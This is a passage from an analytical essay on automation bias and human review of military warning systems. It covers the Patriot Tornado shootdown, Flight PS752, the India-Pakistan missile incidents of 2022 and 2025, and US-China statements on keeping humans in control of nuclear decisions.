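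The soldiers lacked several pieces of information. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world and not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado met these criteria as it started to descend.

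The soldiers could have waited, and the inquiry found that the software would probably then have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing. But the army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. American investigators concluded that the soldiers had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

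The problem went beyond one crew. American Patriot units fired on 11 occasions in that campaign, nine times at ballistic missiles and twice at friendly aircraft. The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 that the system took for a ballistic missile. In an Army Research Laboratory report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) recounts that earlier tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but that this information never reached the crews' training. As the army automated more of the system, operators became supervisors of software, yet their training still consisted mainly of routine drills. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because they did what the army had taught them.

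The designers of Patriot's software had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, against nine missile engagements. The board recommended giving operators more control. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, because Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and none did any damage; a slower crew might have missed one.

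### PS752: silence from headquarters

On 8 January 2020 an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, which had just taken off from Tehran. All 176 people on board died, according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*. Iran was expecting trouble with the United States, which had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran had raised its air-defence alert level at about 4:00 that morning, but the military cleared the flight for departure at 6:10, according to World of Aviation.

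The unit had recently moved, and nobody had properly realigned its radar. The resulting 105-degree error made the airliner appear to come from a different direction. The operator reported a target, heard nothing back and fired, although Iran's procedures forbade firing without an explicit order, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020). Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said a few days later that the operator had ten seconds to decide.

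The missing information was readily available. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) notes that the airliner's transponder was working. A military coordination centre also had civilian radar data and flight information for PS752, according to *Command and Control Failures*, part of a Canadian forensic investigation. A working telephone line to that centre might have been enough to obtain the missing information.

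Iran's final report concentrates on the operator's mistakes. The Canadian report *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* also blames the command system. It argues that the unit's immediate superiors should have noticed such a large misalignment, because the radar would probably have shown earlier flights from the same airport coming from the wrong direction too. The investigators found no evidence of jamming, but they thought the communications might have been overloaded, either because the links had too little capacity or because the commanders had too much to do. The operator could not tell whether his message had failed to arrive or somebody was still considering it.

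### Would a rule to hold fire have helped?

Iran effectively already had one obvious remedy, a rule that a unit must hold fire if it cannot reach its commander. The rule did not save PS752 because the launcher could still fire without an order. A launcher that needed an electronic code from headquarters would have enforced the rule, but an enemy could then disarm every battery in the area by jamming their communications.

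Whether the rule is worth this risk depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, s the chance that firing would stop it, H the number of people it would otherwise kill and F the number who would die if the target were harmless. Counting only lives, firing makes sense if:

p × s × H > (1 − p) × F

Suppose a battery near a civilian airport detects what may be a missile that would kill 20 people, and the crew have an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. If the target might instead be an airliner with 176 people on board, the crew should fire only if they are more than about 92 per cent sure that it is a missile. If the threat is instead to ten soldiers at a desert battery, and the target might be a friendly jet with a crew of two, the same chance of stopping a missile means they should fire if they are more than 20 per cent sure.

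These numbers are invented, and they leave out whatever else the battery protects. But judging by them, a rule to hold fire makes much more sense beside an open airport than in a battle with few civilian flights. A crew with a misaligned radar may also be wrong when it is 95 per cent sure. Iran could have avoided much of the problem by closing the airspace, which would have delayed some passengers but left its air defences armed.

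A rule to hold fire is harder to justify in the case of the Vincennes. In 1987 Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the American frigate Stark, which had not fired at the approaching aircraft. The navy then told its commanders that they did not have to wait for an attack before defending their ships. Holding fire would have saved Flight 655, but many sailors could have died if the aircraft had been an F-14 on an attack run. A less risky procedure would have required the adviser to read the altitude from his own screen before recommending fire. Crowe similarly proposed that officers confirm important reports, particularly those that arrive just before the firing point.

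The Patriot crew could have waited too, but if a real anti-radiation missile had been coming, they would have been risking their own lives. They might also have switched off their radar, which would have given such a missile less to home in on but left the troops they were protecting exposed to ballistic missiles for a time.

### Do people correct machines?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested for automation bias in an aircraft-identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from a human or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

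This result is awkward for armed forces, because a short introductory course might produce officers who know just enough to trust the software. But the researchers did not randomly assign participants' knowledge of AI, so something else about the moderately informed group could explain the difference. The participants were also members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong.

A smaller experiment, for an undergraduate thesis, gave 113 people a problem much like Petrov's in 1983. They read about five crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators, and had 1 minute and 45 seconds per crisis to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not look especially alarming, but the supposed AI system put the chance of a North Korean launch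 at 67 per cent and recommended striking first.

| Group | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had made an obvious error in one of them | 9.1% |

Seeing the AI fail once therefore removed the effect. This is encouraging because an army could add such failures to its exercises at little cost. Patriot crews, by contrast, went to war believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

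The evidence is thin, however. Each group had only a few dozen people, so about eight participants account for the whole difference. Most participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so people may simply have trusted an adviser with a good record. The experiment also tested the failure's effect within a single session, while a real operator might see the software work perfectly for years afterwards. Because the AI was wrong in the final crisis, the result does not show whether people who had seen it fail would also ignore a correct warning.

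More recent work suggests that people's trust in AI depends on what they already believe. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop where military advisers, behavioural scientists and others played through a simulated nuclear crisis. They tended to accept the AI's output when it matched their views and set it aside otherwise. Few groups said they had asked what assumptions were built into the system or how they would detect an error. This would make human review weakest when the person and the software make the same mistake. However, the workshop did not measure the size of these effects, and its findings come mostly from what participants said afterwards.

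### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing, which Johnson recommends for military headquarters, is meant to interrupt this kind of easy agreement. In one version, people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. In another, they must name an alternative explanation, so a Patriot operator might say "friendly jet with a broken transponder" before firing. The doctors' diagnostic timeout is a third version.

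In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs on 199 people who were using an AI to help choose healthier ingredients for meals. One design asked for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion, another made people wait for the suggestion, and the third showed it only on request. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing an explanation with each suggestion did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. An armed force could order its officers to use an unpopular design, but those who don't enjoy effortful thinking might still benefit less.

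Later research found another drawback. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who examined images with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording an answer did not lengthen the task.

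So recording a first judgment can make people more independent without making them more accurate. On Vincennes it might even have done harm, because the adviser already believed he was facing an F-14 and would have recorded that. Naming an alternative would probably have helped more, if it had led him to check on his screen whether the aircraft was climbing like an airliner. Neither experiment involved weapons or an enemy, so it is uncertain how well the techniques would work in battle.

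### What a reviewer needs

A human review point needs four things to be more than a formality: time, independent information, authority to refuse and a safe default.

A reviewer needs time to check the AI's output as well as to decide what to do. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that verifying an AI's nuclear warning could use up all the time the AI saves. Commanders can also leave reviewers short of time by setting quotas, even when no missile is on its way. The article cites press reports from Israel in which an anonymous source described spending about 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender system had marked, mainly to check that the person was male. Another source said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

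A second source of information is independent if it can be right when the first is wrong. In 1988, the task force commander had the rank to stop Rogers but had no independent source of data.

People given the authority to refuse also need protection when they use it. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who wrongly overrides the software will take the blame, while one who follows it can blame the software. The official response to Flight 655 may have reinforced this lesson. Crist gave the air-defence adviser a letter of censure for failing to check his information, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Leniency towards an officer who erred under fire is understandable, but armed forces would need to promise the same to an officer who doubts a warning that turns out to be real.

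The safe default is what happens when the reviewer is unsure or cannot be reached. The shootdown of Flight PS752 showed that this default has to work even if a frightened operator does not cooperate.

### A procedure for one missile warning

In an invented example, a military base lies near an open civilian airport. The base's software reports a cruise missile that would arrive in four minutes, and the crew has three minutes to launch an interceptor.

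| Time after the alarm | Step |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Everyone takes shelter, and the crew prepares an interceptor. |
| 0:00–0:30 | The first officer sees the object's speed, altitude, direction and transponder reply, but not the software's classification, and records "missile", "aircraft" or "unsure". |
| 0:30–1:00 | The classification appears. The officer names the likeliest harmless explanation and a fact that would support it. |
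| 0:00–1:30 | A second officer, who cannot see the first officer's screen, checks civilian flight data and a neighbouring radar. |
| 1:30–2:00 | Both officers report to the commander, reading the figures from their own screens. |
| 2:00–3:00 | The commander fires only if the second officer's sources also indicate a missile. Without an answer by 3:00, the launcher stays locked. |

The pause does little harm at first, because people are already taking shelter and the interceptor is almost ready. The alarm has already given the first officer reason to think something is wrong, so that officer's judgment is only partly independent and the second officer matters more.

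Suppose the software raises 100 alarms over several years, 20 for real missiles and 80 for aircraft. Using their own sources, the second officer correctly identifies 18 of the missiles but mistakes 4 of the aircraft for missiles. A commander who always followed the software would fire at all 80 aircraft. With the procedure, the commander fires at only 4 of them but lets 2 missiles through. If the second officer repeats the software's classification, the commander still fires at all 80 aircraft, after a delay.

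Letting two missiles through might be acceptable if it spares 76 aircraft, depending on what the missiles would hit. The locked launcher is a bigger weakness, because every missile would get through while the link to the second officer's sources was down. The base would need a second link and an agreement that the airport would stop departures if both links failed. The commander could unlock the launcher once the sky was clear of airliners.

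The Patriot crew in Kuwait had only a minute, too little time to complete this procedure. When time is that short, most of the checking has to happen before the alarm. Someone could have loaded the missing codes and narrowed the software's criteria to the missiles Iraq was likely to have. The Ministry of Defence reports that the senior RAF commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its transponder with a control authority after take-off. That test might have revealed the fault while the Tornado was still on its way out.

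## India and Pakistan in 2022 and 2025

The people who could have identified the Tornado and Flight PS752 were on the same side as the crews who fired. When a missile comes from a rival state, the people who know most about it work in that state's headquarters, and they may have reasons to lie. India and Pakistan, neighbours with nuclear weapons, faced this problem in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, and again in May 2025, when the two countries fought for four days.

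In both 2022 and 2025, India and Pakistan had a telephone line available between their directors-general of military operations (DGMOs), the generals who run each army's operations. The 1963 hotline, by contrast, connected Washington and Moscow.

### Seven minutes in March 2022

At 18:43:43 Pakistani time on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air force detected a fast object 104 kilometres inside India. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the flight from official statements and open sources. The object flew south-west, turned north-west after 70 or 80 kilometres, crossed the border at 18:46:45 and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29. It damaged property but injured nobody.

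Pakistani officers therefore had three minutes before the missile crossed the border and less than four more before it hit the ground. They could measure its speed and direction but could not tell what it carried or where it would land. By the next day they had the wreckage, and military officials described the missile as "certainly unarmed", but they still could not name its type. The evidence points to a BrahMos, a supersonic missile that India developed with Russia. American air force intelligence lists the BrahMos as conventional, but an unnamed Pakistani official told Reuters that it could carry a nuclear warhead, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*. An officer who shared that view would have had to consider that it might be a nuclear attack even after identifying the missile correctly.

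Pakistan may also have missed the start of the flight. Indian officials said the launch took place near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from where Pakistani radar picked up the missile. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this location is probably right, because India has a known BrahMos base there. A year later, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named a different launch site, Suratgarh, in *Pakistan reiterates its concern on India’s irresponsible firing of BrahMos supersonic missile* (2023).

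Pakistani officials said they had not tried to shoot the missile down because their peacetime rules differ from those for a war or a crisis. It is less certain why Pakistan did not retaliate. Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed sources who said that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. The Pakistani army did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and the foreign ministry later spoke only of "exemplary restraint". But the sources' account is plausible, because relations were fairly calm at the time and a single missile that hits no military target makes little sense as an attack, just as five missiles made little sense to Petrov.

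### Two days without an explanation

Pakistani officials and Bloomberg's sources both said that India did not use the hotline. Bloomberg's sources said that Indian air force officers instead moved to shut down the missile systems to prevent any further launches. An Indian press report claimed that India had told Pakistan about the accident before Pakistan made it public. *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, from the Pakistani think tank CASS, replies that no official Indian statement mentions such a message.

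Pakistan announced the incident on 10 March. India's defence ministry expressed "deep regret" on 11 March and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance (The Wire, *India Expresses Deep Regret Over Accidental Firing of Missile at Pakistan*, 2022). On 15 March the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that India had learned only later where the missile landed (Rediff, 2022). In August the air force announced that it had dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures (Kadidal, 2022). The official explanation had changed from technical malfunction to human error. The Federation of American Scientists points out that India had just sold BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for $375 million, which gave it a financial reason to prefer the second explanation.

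One of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, later went to court. A government lawyer told the judges that the accident "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. The air force said the crew knew that the missile's combat connectors were still attached to a junction box but failed to stop the launcher's commander. Sharma replied that he could not have prevented the launch, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024). Both sides were arguing about who was to blame, so their claims should be treated with more caution than the radar times.

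A call probably would not have reached Pakistan before the missile did. Someone in India would have had to notice the launch, work out where the missile was going, get permission to call and find the right Pakistani officer, all within minutes. But a call soon afterwards could have helped a great deal. Pakistan reportedly stopped all air traffic for nearly six hours and kept front-line bases on alert until 14 March. During that time its officers needed to know whether a second missile was coming, and India could have told them that it was shutting its launchers down.

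The caller could have said that India had launched one missile by mistake and was making sure that no more followed. It would have been wiser not to say what caused the mistake, because India later changed its first explanation, and even an honest correction can make the original statement look like a lie.

When India explained that the missile had been fired by accident, Pakistan did not accept the explanation. The Pakistani Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Indian official acceptance of "Accidental Firing" of Missile* (2022) rejected "simplistic explanations" and demanded a joint investigation. Pakistan's Press Information Department asked, among other questions, whether India's armed forces or "some rogue elements" had handled the missile. This is a difficult question for any government that reports an accident. If Pakistan believes that nobody in Delhi ordered the launch, it has less reason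 to retaliate but more reason to worry about who controls India's missiles.

The two countries already notify each other before testing ballistic missiles, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos.

### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in the part of Kashmir that India administers. India accused Pakistan of sponsoring the attack. Pakistan denied it, called the attack a "false flag operation" and offered to take part in a joint investigation, which India refused. McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials for *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*. Some of the Indians attributed the refusal to what happened after the 2008 Mumbai attacks, when India gave Pakistan evidence and, in India's view, Pakistan took no meaningful action.

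Early on 7 May India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as terrorist camps. India says it used the hotline that day to tell Pakistan that the operation was limited and would stop if Pakistan did not escalate. It also said publicly that it had avoided military targets. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) finds evidence that Pakistan shot down up to four Indian aircraft (Pakistan claims six), and suggests that the losses may have been partly due to India leaving Pakistan's air defences alone. Restraint that puts India's own pilots at risk should be easier to believe than a phone call. But two of the targets were in cities in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, where India had not struck so deeply since 1971, and Pakistan still saw the attack as an escalation.

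That night, according to India, Pakistan attacked fifteen places with drones and missiles. The Pakistani military denied making any such attacks until the last night of the fighting. On the morning of 8 May India attacked air-defence radars in Pakistan and described this as a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity". To Pakistanis who believed their military, India seemed to have attacked again without cause. The generals presumably knew whether they had sent the drones, but some of the Pakistani elite were complaining in private that the government should already have hit back.

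The American vice-president, JD Vance, said on 8 May that the war was "fundamentally none of our business". A day later, after new intelligence alarmed the White House, he phoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. Press accounts disagree about what the intelligence was. Vance made the call several hours before India struck the Nur Khan airbase near Islamabad, although some accounts say that Washington was reacting to that strike. The table gives the rest of the sequence in Indian time, half an hour ahead of Pakistan's.

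| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May, 21:30 | Vance warns Modi of a high probability of "dramatic escalation". |
| 10 May, after midnight | India intercepts a suspected Pakistani ballistic missile. |
| 02:30–03:00 | India hits Nur Khan, one of at least 11 sites it strikes that night. Pakistan attacks Indian bases with drones and missiles. |
| 08:00 | Reuters reports that Pakistan's prime minister has called a meeting of the body that oversees its nuclear weapons. |
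| By 08:30 | Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir. |
| 09:15 | Pakistan's DGMO calls India's, who does not answer. |
| 11:00 | Indian officials promise not to escalate if Pakistan does the same. Pakistan's defence minister denies that any nuclear meeting is scheduled. |
| By 11:30 | Rubio has spoken to India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar. |
| 13:15 | The two DGMOs speak briefly. |
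| 15:30 | They agree to a ceasefire from 17:00. |
| 17:25 | President Donald Trump announces the ceasefire. |

*Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls the 2025 fighting the worst direct violence between the two countries since their 1999 war. But both governments kept to some limits. There is no evidence that either side's piloted aircraft entered the other's airspace, and ground forces exchanged fire only in Kashmir. Some of McClafferty's interviewees also credited a 1988 agreement in which each country promised not to attack the other's nuclear facilities.

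### Deepfakes and other uses of AI

False reports made these limits harder to see. Deepfakes showed Indian officials apologising to Pakistan and Pakistani leaders conceding defeat. The Indian air force denied rumours that India had bombed a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. Some of the false information came from officials. In the early hours of 10 May, Pakistan's chief military spokesman said that India had fired six missiles that landed inside India. The Stimson Center found no evidence for this and suggests that Pakistan either wanted a pretext for using ballistic missiles or had misread signs of a coming Indian attack.

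A dedicated line between two generals is useful in these conditions because each can be fairly sure who is speaking. It does not help the public, who have only the videos to go on and who put pressure on their leaders.

Less is publicly known about military uses of AI. APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* reports that neither country has AI running its nuclear launch systems, but both are rapidly adding it to their conventional forces, which could leave less time for decisions. Johnson cites reports of a calming use, in which analytic tools helped clarify activity at Pakistani bases during a recent crisis, reducing the risk that someone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

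### What ended the fighting?

India describes the ceasefire as a bilateral agreement that Pakistan requested, and many Indians believe the strikes of 10 May forced Pakistan to ask. Pakistan thanked the United States for its diplomacy and maintains that its deterrent held. Trump claimed credit for mediation and later said he had offered trade as an inducement, which India denies.

The times of the calls support part of each account. Pakistan asked for the ceasefire, and the two generals agreed to it over their hotline. But Rubio had spoken to Munir before the Pakistani general's first call. An Indian journalist close to Modi's government also reports that Rubio told Jaishankar that Pakistan was willing to stop, and Jaishankar reportedly replied that any proposal had to come through the hotline. The offer therefore seems to have gone through Washington before it reached the Indian general.

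Pakistan's reasons for agreeing to stop are less clear. The Indian strikes probably mattered, since they had happened only hours earlier. But Pakistan's leaders made their decision before they could have known much about the damage they had done to India, and they may have felt that hitting back was enough. India could also have kept fighting if it thought it was winning easily. American persuasion was not sufficient by itself, because Vance's call did not prevent the worst night of the conflict. The Stimson Center's explanation, a combination of military pressure and outside persuasion, fits the evidence best, though the sequence of events does not show whether either would have worked alone.

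The hotline let the generals turn a political decision into an agreement with a starting time. McClafferty reports that both sides used it throughout the crisis, but the published chronology lists contacts only on 7 and 10 May. Interviewees stressed that the generals could agree only to what their political leaders had already accepted. This may explain the four-hour gap between the first unanswered call and the first conversation. India says its general was in a meeting, while the Stimson Center suspects that the government was deciding what he should say. The delay was risky because Pakistan reportedly feared an attack on the port of Karachi that morning.

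Other direct channels did less. Shortly before the fighting, Pakistan made its intelligence chief national security adviser to revive a dormant link with his Indian counterpart, but its military later said the two had not spoken directly. In March 2026, McClafferty was still calling for stronger bilateral arrangements because American help had been uneven. The need may be greater next time, because both governments believe they succeeded. Pervaiz (2026) also argues in *One Year After Pahalgam* that these competing narratives affect what could happen next.

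### A call that nobody makes

Johnson's fictional crisis of 2029, the companion to the Starfire scenario, also begins with an attack in Kashmir. India's decision-support system, Trinetra, gives a 74 per cent chance that Pakistan is preparing a nuclear signal (a visible move meant as a warning) within 72 hours. Its evidence includes fuel convoys at night and closed roads near missile brigades. An analyst objects that Pakistan holds its annual exercise at this time of year, that there is no sign of warheads being fitted to missiles, and that the hotlines are working. The defence minister asks what will happen if the analyst is wrong, then orders the military to disperse some forces, strengthen air defences and increase patrols, all "quietly".

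Pakistan's system, Shaheen, detects these moves and reports an 81 per cent chance that India is preparing to strike Pakistan's leadership. Pakistan moves a missile battery and closes two bases. Trinetra treats this as confirmation, and India goes on alert without anyone using the hotline.

Events could take a different course between the analyst's objection and the minister's order. India has up to three days, so it has time for a phone call. Its Director General of Military Operations could ask his Pakistani counterpart whether the annual exercise has begun, which roads it uses and when the convoys will go home. The minister could hold back the dispersal until the answers arrive.

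This would change the inputs to both systems. Trinetra could stop counting scheduled convoys as a warning, but someone would have to enter the schedule, since its sources are satellite images, intercepted messages, freight records and social media. Shaheen would have no Indian dispersal to detect. The second effect is more reliable because it depends only on India's restraint, not on whether India believes Pakistan's answer. If the minister insisted on dispersing the forces anyway, the general could at least tell Pakistan beforehand, which would give Shaheen's operators another explanation for the moves.

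### Why leaders might not believe the answer

McClafferty notes that the hotline went unused in some earlier crises because each side feared that the other would use it to deceive. Asking a question also reveals what the asker is watching. If India asks about fuel convoys, Pakistan may hide the next ones.

Suppose India starts with Trinetra's figure of 74 per cent, and that Pakistan would say "it's an exercise" whether or not this was true. The answer is then worthless, and the probability stays at 74 per cent. But suppose the Pakistani general adds that the convoys will return to their depots by six that evening. If this really is an exercise, there might be a 90 per cent chance that Indian satellites see them return. If Pakistan is preparing a nuclear signal and needs the fuel near its missiles, the chance might be only 20 per cent. Once the convoys have returned, the probability that Pakistan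 is preparing a signal is:

(0.74 × 0.2) / (0.74 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 0.9) ≈ 0.39

These numbers are invented, except for Trinetra's figure. A 39 per cent chance of a nuclear signal is still alarming, but it is a much weaker reason to disperse forces.

Pakistan's question is harder to answer because a country planning a surprise strike has a strong reason to deny it, while one preparing a nuclear signal wants its rival to notice eventually and so has limited reason to lie. India could back up its denial by returning its forces to their usual bases. They would be easier to destroy there, which would make the denial convincing but might also lead the minister to refuse. The United States could check India's claim with its own satellites if both sides trusted it and it was willing to get involved.

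Even an honest answer would sometimes leave the purpose of a strike unclear. Nur Khan, the airbase that India struck on 10 May 2025, shares a military compound with the organisation that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations, although the offices are more than a kilometre away. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that India had not meant to attack nuclear facilities. One said that hitting a target so close to them was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. If Pakistan's general had phoned that night to ask what the strike meant, he might have heard either explanation from someone who believed it.

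A hotline is better suited to explaining an accident or arranging a ceasefire than to giving assurances about future plans, because the other side can soon check the first two. In 2022 Pakistan could have checked a claim that the launch was an accident by watching for a second missile, and in 2025 both armies could see whether the firing stopped at five o'clock. Neither army could check what the other planned to do the following week.

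## The US–China commitment to human control and the channels behind it

In May 2025, the Indian general waited four hours to speak to his Pakistani counterpart. American officials have sometimes waited longer to speak to a Chinese counterpart, although the US and China have more telephone lines than India and Pakistan do and have made a public promise about AI and nuclear weapons.

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). American officials had spent a couple of years trying to get this commitment. It is one sentence long, and the two sides didn't sign it, but each government included it in its public summary of the meeting. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, says in ChinaTalk's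 *Nukes and AI* that he wouldn't call it an agreement, but that it shows both countries have the same intent.

### What the sentence leaves out

Both governments in Johnson's fictional Taiwan war could have kept the commitment to human control, because people approved the strikes that the software recommended. The commitment doesn't cover conventional weapons, which China used in the strike that set off the nuclear exchange. It also doesn't cover warning systems or advice about targets, so a leader could keep full control of the decision while software supplied everything the leader knew about the attack.

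Even the meaning of "the decision" is not entirely clear. Vaddi imagines a president approving a single plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then finding and hitting the targets themselves. No American nuclear weapon works this way today, but a government that built such a weapon could argue that a human had made the decision. Chris McGuire, another former official, thinks the first use of nuclear weapons must be a human decision, but expects leaders to delegate a great deal once a nuclear war has started.

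The sentence also gives neither country a way to check the other's compliance. An inspector can count missiles, but software that drafts options for a president looks like any other software, and both armed forces keep their command systems secret. AI Frontiers cites some indirect evidence about China, a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. That is somewhat reassuring, but a secret project would not appear in a published request.

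### Related rules

| Rule | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Policy that a later president can change |
| Paper by the United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control of the same kinds of action | Political commitment |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching sentences in two summaries |
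| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | A human in the loop for nuclear decisions | Statement of policy by Congress |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Human control where AI is part of nuclear command and communications | Recommendation |

The American wording of 2022 is the broadest of the national promises. McGuire recalls that when he suggested a statement on AI and nuclear decisions in mid-2021, puzzled defence officials wondered why anyone would want to hand such decisions to a machine. He thinks the sentence got into the review partly because officials had more important things to argue about. Britain and France also adopted versions of it in 2022, and the three countries submitted theirs to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China accepted only the narrower 2024 version.

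AI Frontiers lists section 1638 among the laws that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions. But the section is a statement of policy, so it doesn't make violations an offence or appoint anyone to inspect for them, and it binds only the United States.

The UN resolution passed with more than a hundred votes in favour, but the United States and Russia voted against it, even though the text was close to stated US policy. A government may oppose such a text because it does not want other countries to define how it runs its nuclear forces, for example. Still, the vote makes a shared rule look further off than the national statements suggest.

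The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members held another review conference in the spring of 2026, but it apparently did not settle the question of human control. In September, Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association, wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that there were still "no agreed definitions, rules of the road, or accountability mechanisms" for keeping a human in the loop, and that the nuclear powers had not held sustained talks on how to do it.

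### Does the promise still stand?

President Donald Trump returned to office two months after the Lima summit. He and Xi met in South Korea in 2025 and reached a trade deal covering fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and semiconductors, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

AI was on the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on it. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. Their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

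Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That wording would cover the use of nuclear weapons and other major operations, including the conventional strikes that the 2024 sentence leaves out.

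So the promise probably still stands in December 2026, and may have expanded. But the new version is less well documented than the old one. It comes from a television interview with a finance minister, who first said it covered "any military decisions" and within a few minutes said it covered only "major" ones. A battery that fires automatically at an incoming missile would violate the promise under the first description, but might not under the second. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an operator who spends 20 seconds on a target is involved but may not be in control. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

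The one joint text from Shenzhen that deals with nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI. In it, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)). China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia (Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

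### Who can call whom

The two presidents have had a direct line since 1998, and the defence ministries since 2008. In September 2024 the admiral in charge of US forces in the Pacific held a first call with the general who commands China's southern theatre, which includes the South China Sea. Lower-ranking officers also meet under a 1998 agreement to discuss safety at sea and in the air. In most of these channels, one side has to request a conversation and the other decides whether to have it.

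On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing without permission at a Chinese base on the island. For hours, Chinese officials did not answer calls from American diplomats, who needed to find out where the crew were and explain the landing. China held the crew for 11 days.

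In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister straight afterwards. The two defence ministries had had a direct phone line for 15 years, but the Chinese ministry refused the call. It later said the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

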